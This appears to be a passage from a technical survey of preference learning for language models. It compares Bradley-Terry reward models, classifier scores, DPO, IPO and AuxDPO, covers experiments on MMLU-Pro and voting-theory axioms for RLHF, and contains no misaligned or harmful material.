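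When trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the classifier estimates log(p₊/p₋), the log ratio of chosen to rejected frequency. This generally differs from the Bradley-Terry score unless the triplets are independent. For poems A, B and C, with strengths 1, 2 and 4 and equally frequent comparisons, the classifier ranks the poems correctly but exaggerates the differences between their scores. Picking the best of several samples therefore gives the same result with either score. However, a language model trained with β = 1 from equal reference probabilities would produce C 67% of the time using the classifier's scores, compared with 57% using Bradley-Terry scores.

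Ignoring the opponent can also put responses in the wrong order. If we add a poem D with strength 8, and judges nearly always compare A with B or C with D, then B wins two thirds of its comparisons and C only one third. The classifier therefore ranks B above C, although judges who compare them prefer C at odds of 2 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this error if a few comparisons link the two pairs.

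Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with the annotations also agrees with the true order, but the conditions are strict. For example, the model is guaranteed to order about 91% of pairs correctly if it matches 99.95% of annotations and the annotators are right about 99.5% of the time on practically every pair. Human annotators are far less consistent, so the case for classifiers rests mainly on the experiments.

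Sun and colleagues ran over 12,000 experiments with six language models. They treated the scores of an existing reward model as the true scores and simulated annotators who chose between responses with logistic noise. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, and measured the true score of the pick. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 annotations. The classifiers' performance also fell less as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%. When fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, the Bradley-Terry models did better.

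The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the classifiers' advantage came from handling noisy labels better, not from any failure of the Bradley-Terry assumption. The evaluation only picked the best of 500 responses, so it does not measure how a language model would behave after training on the classifiers' scores.

In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts worked better than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in score, so the simulated annotator made fewer mistakes. But the simulated annotator used one scale for all prompts, which a person may not have when choosing between a poem and an answer to a tax question.

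### The same assumption in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, obtains its score by solving the formula for the regularised optimum for r:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss removes Z(x), because both responses answer the same prompt. The loss for one triplet is then

−log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

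In DPO, the language model's probabilities determine one score per response, so the preferences they imply always satisfy the cycle condition. If the language model could represent any distribution, DPO would reach the same result as fitting a separate score to each response and then finding the regularised optimum. When the judges' preferences violate the condition, DPO therefore returns the same kind of projection as a reward model, which also depends on how often judges compared each pair.

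The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. If the reference model gives each response with probability 0.10, lowering the chosen response's probability to 0.05 and the rejected response's to 0.01 reduces the loss, even though the model now gives the chosen response half as often.

### When one response always wins

Azar and colleagues identified a failure of DPO in 2023 that arises when preferences are certain. Let g be the amount by which training raises the log-odds of producing y rather than y′, compared with the reference model. If y wins every recorded comparison with y′, the pair's loss is

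−log σ(βg),

which keeps falling as g grows. The loss has no finite minimum, and in the limit the model never produces y′, however large β is. A developer who raises β to keep the model near the reference only changes how quickly the loss falls. It drops to 0.01 at g = 46 if β = 0.1 and at g = 4.6 if β = 1, but further growth still lowers it in both cases. If y′ wins one comparison in a hundred, the best g is finite, at 4.6/β.

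Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so y wins every recorded comparison even if only 60% of judges prefer it. The loss sets no limit on g, though shared parameters and early stopping can keep it finite in practice.

A separate reward model offers some protection against overfitting. If regularisation stops its training at a score difference of 5, the regularised optimum raises the log-odds by only 5/β. *Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (2024) attributes the overfitting to the combination of the unbounded logarithm of the odds and the absence of an explicit reward model.

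### The identity-based loss

Azar and colleagues first put DPO into a more general form. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents it, the developer maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′ | x))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the trained model, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ, Ψ is any function that never decreases, and τ plays the part of β. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the first term is the average of r(x, y) − r(x, y′). The average of r(x, y′) doesn't depend on the trained model, so the optimum is the same as before.

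Their reply to the failure is to use the probability itself, Ψ(p) = p. This method is called identity preference optimization, or IPO. The optimum is then

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(p(y ≻ μ | x)/τ),

where p(y ≻ μ | x) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. It lies between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), even if one of them always wins.

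*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives the loss that developers can apply to a preference dataset. With g defined for the chosen response against the rejected one, it is

(g − 1/(2τ))².

Each record pulls g towards a fixed target instead of pushing it up without limit. If y wins with probability p, a fraction p of the pair's records pull y's g towards 1/(2τ) and the rest pull it towards −1/(2τ), so the loss for that pair alone is lowest at g = (p − 1/2)/τ. The table compares this with DPO's minimum, log(p/(1 − p))/β, for β = τ = 1.

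| Probability that y wins | g under DPO | g under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.50 |

IPO's drawback is that it hardly distinguishes strong preferences from near-certain ones. Raising a preference probability from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by 11 but adds only 0.09 to g. If judges reject one response 90% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, perhaps because the second is dangerous, IPO treats the two almost alike.

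IPO doesn't assume that Bradley-Terry scores exist, but it still gives each response one number, its average probability of winning. In a balanced cycle, these averages are equal, so the optimum is the reference model. The averages change if μ, the distribution that opponents are sampled from, favours some opponents, so IPO's optimum also depends on how opponents are sampled. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback* states that a version of IPO that samples new responses during training is equivalent to an algorithm for Nash learning.

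### Direct preference optimization as a misspecified estimator

DPO can be misspecified even when the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that a language model with a limited number of parameters cannot represent every distribution, so its implied scores may not be able to match the true ones. The paper proves that DPO then finds the closest scores the model can represent, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. This is another case of the projection theorem, with the error coming from the language model instead of the judges.

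An example with three responses and one parameter, θ, shows what can go wrong. Responses A, B and C have true scores of 1, 2 and 0, and the model gives them with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so all three are equally likely. Raising A's probability relative to C's requires a higher θ, which lowers the probability of B, the response with the highest true score.

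Suppose β = 1 and nearly all comparisons are between A and C. DPO matches their score difference of 1 by setting θ = 1. The model gives A 67% of the time, C 24%, and B, the best response, only 9%. Its average true score falls from 1 to 0.85. If nearly all comparisons are between A and B instead, DPO sets θ = −0.5 and B's probability rises to 51%. A developer who learned the true scores before maximising the regularised objective within the same family of models would raise B's probability to 66% and the average score to 1.42. Unlimited data would not change DPO's result, because the example already uses exact preference probabilities.

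Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the score of each response in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to score changes that would leave the regularised optimum roughly the same. The numbers can therefore absorb the misfit without moving the language model in the wrong direction.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the other source of error, preferences that no scores can reproduce. For three randomly drawn responses to a prompt, the paper adds the log-odds that the first is preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The average square of this sum, called the triangle-curl I, is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. A language model's excess loss is its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor. If the model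 can represent the best-fitting scores, its excess loss is at most I/24. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²I/6, however large the network is.

In the cycle where each preference has probability 0.7, the log-odds around the loop sum to 2.54. Only the two ninths of random draws that contain three different responses contribute, so I = 2/9 × 2.54² = 1.44. The bounds put the excess loss between about 0.02 and 0.060, and the exact value is 0.055, close to the upper bound. The theory requires the log-odds to have a finite average square, so it excludes preferences with probability 0 or 1, which cause DPO's unlimited growth.

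Wills and colleagues also consider how often training shifts the model towards the response that judges prefer, relative to the reference model. This rate falls short of the best possible rate by at most √(2 × excess loss). For the cycle, this bound allows a shortfall of up to 33 percentage points, but equal scores fall only 13 points short. Wills and colleagues caution that the rate does not measure the quality of the responses, since both responses in a pair can become less likely.

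Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that DPO and training with a reward model optimise different objectives unless the regularised optimum already favours the response that humans prefer. Their own formulas don't support this. Consider a reference model that gives the worse response 100 times as often as the better one. If the better response scores 2 higher and β = 1, the regularised optimum still gives the worse response 100/e² ≈ 13.5 times as often. DPO's loss for the pair is lowest at the same ratio, because the substitution used to derive it holds whichever response the reference model favours. Yang and colleagues are right that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model will come to favour the preferred response, but the regularised optimum doesn't guarantee this either. They propose adding an explicit constraint that requires the model to favour the preferred response.

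### Experiments with trained models

Gopalan and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and AuxDPO by training Llama-3.1-8B with each and testing it on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro. In one setting they trained it on general preferences from UltraFeedback. In the other they trained it on separate MMLU-Pro questions, with the correct answer as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. The table gives the share of correct answers.

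| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

IPO, which doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, did better than DPO in both settings. But its lead was only 0.6 points after training on MMLU-Pro, where the correct answer is always preferred and DPO's unlimited growth should matter most. AuxDPO, which keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, did best in both settings.

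IPO's advantage was also inconsistent across other tests. For two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers measured how often training made the chosen response more likely than the rejected one on MMLU-Pro and a newer version of RewardBench. IPO improved on the untrained model more than DPO did in four of eight cases and less in the other four.

These results don't isolate the effect of the Bradley-Terry assumption, because DPO and IPO also differ in how far they move the model from the reference and how they weight individual records. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback* describes a cleaner demonstration by Azar and colleagues on a small synthetic problem, where DPO overfitted and IPO did not. The experiments with the General Preference Model are no more decisive, since correcting for response length reversed most of its gains in win rate.

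### The dispute over voting axioms

A reward model combines many judges' preferences into one ranking, so one can hold it to the standards of voting theory. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, consider four:

- Pareto optimality: if all judges prefer one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- Majority consistency: if more than half of the judges rank the same response first, it gets the highest score.
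- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking, the scores follow that ranking.
- Condorcet consistency: if one response beats every other by a majority, it gets the highest score.

With many labels per pair and a free score for each response, the Bradley-Terry fit satisfies only the first. It violates the other three in the earlier example with five labelers, where three labelers rank C first but A gets the highest score.

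*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) shows that even Pareto optimality can fail if the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features. Judges in its setting compare all pairs equally often, so uneven sampling does not cause the failure. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the result covers a broad class of convex losses, and the proof adds a response that is nearly identical to another.

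For example, suppose 60% of judges prefer longer responses, 40% prefer shorter ones, and all of them consider clarity only when two responses are equally long. Response A has length 1 and clarity 0, B has length 2 and clarity 0, and C has length 6 and clarity 1. A fourth response, C′, is the same as C but very slightly clearer, so every judge prefers it to C.

The longer response wins 60% of the time, however much longer it is. But in a weighted sum, a difference of five units counts five times as much as a difference of one. The longest responses are also the clearest, so the fit compensates by giving length a weight of 0.20 and clarity a weight of −0.51. As a result, C′ scores below C, even though every judge would prefer C′.

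The assumption of fixed features holds for a linear layer on a frozen language model, but not for a reward model whose features change during training. Such a model could learn that the size of the length difference doesn't matter. Ge and colleagues also adapt the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many others they beat by a majority, to linear scores. The adapted rule satisfies both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines what is lost by imposing these axioms. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work showing that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can satisfy another axiom, which concerns near-duplicate responses.

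Xiao and colleagues defend the usual practice under different assumptions. They let each response's score vary freely and assume that exactly one labeler judges every pair of responses. Each recorded preference probability is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is its number of wins. A response that beats all others has the most wins and gets the highest score, and if the verdicts form a ranking, the scores reproduce it. Pairwise majority and Condorcet consistency therefore hold. Pareto optimality and majority consistency still fail, partly because single verdicts can form a cycle.

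| Requirement | Many labels per pair | One label per pair | Majority-vote labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | yes | no | yes |
| Majority consistency | no | no | yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | no | yes | yes |
| Condorcet consistency | no | yes | yes |

To support their assumption, Xiao and colleagues cite the high cost of second labels and OpenAI's published procedure, in which a labeler ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. But if one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, there is only one opinion to follow, which is easy to do.

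The larger problem is that the "majority" on each pair is a single recorded label. In an earlier example, judges prefer A to B and A to C with probability 0.51 each, and B to C with probability 0.99. Most judges prefer A to each of the others, but with one label per pair, A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.51², or 26%, while B wins both of its own with probability 0.49 × 0.99, or 49%. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts averages over such labels, which recovers the population's probabilities and therefore the Borda order. The theorem thus shows that the scores follow the recorded labels, which may not reflect what most judges prefer. The two groups' theorems are compatible, and neither guarantees that a reward model trained on sparse labels will follow the majority of the population.

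Xiao and colleagues also propose collecting several labels per pair and training only on the majority's choice. The fit then ranks responses by the Copeland rule and, if every labeler gives a complete ranking, satisfies all four requirements. In the example, however, it takes about 6,800 labelers for the majority to have a 95% chance of choosing A over B.

Majority-vote labels also discard the strength of preferences, since majorities of 51% and 99% both become certain wins. Xiao and colleagues suggest that if 60% of judges prefer one of two responses, a fair model might give it 60% of the time. If the scores are fitted to the individual labels, the regularised optimum does this when β = 1 and the reference probabilities are equal. With majority labels, the preferred response always wins, so the best-fitting score difference is unbounded and the optimum gives that response every time. This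 makes no difference to a developer who picks the best of several samples, but using the same labels for DPO leads to the failure that Azar and colleagues identified.
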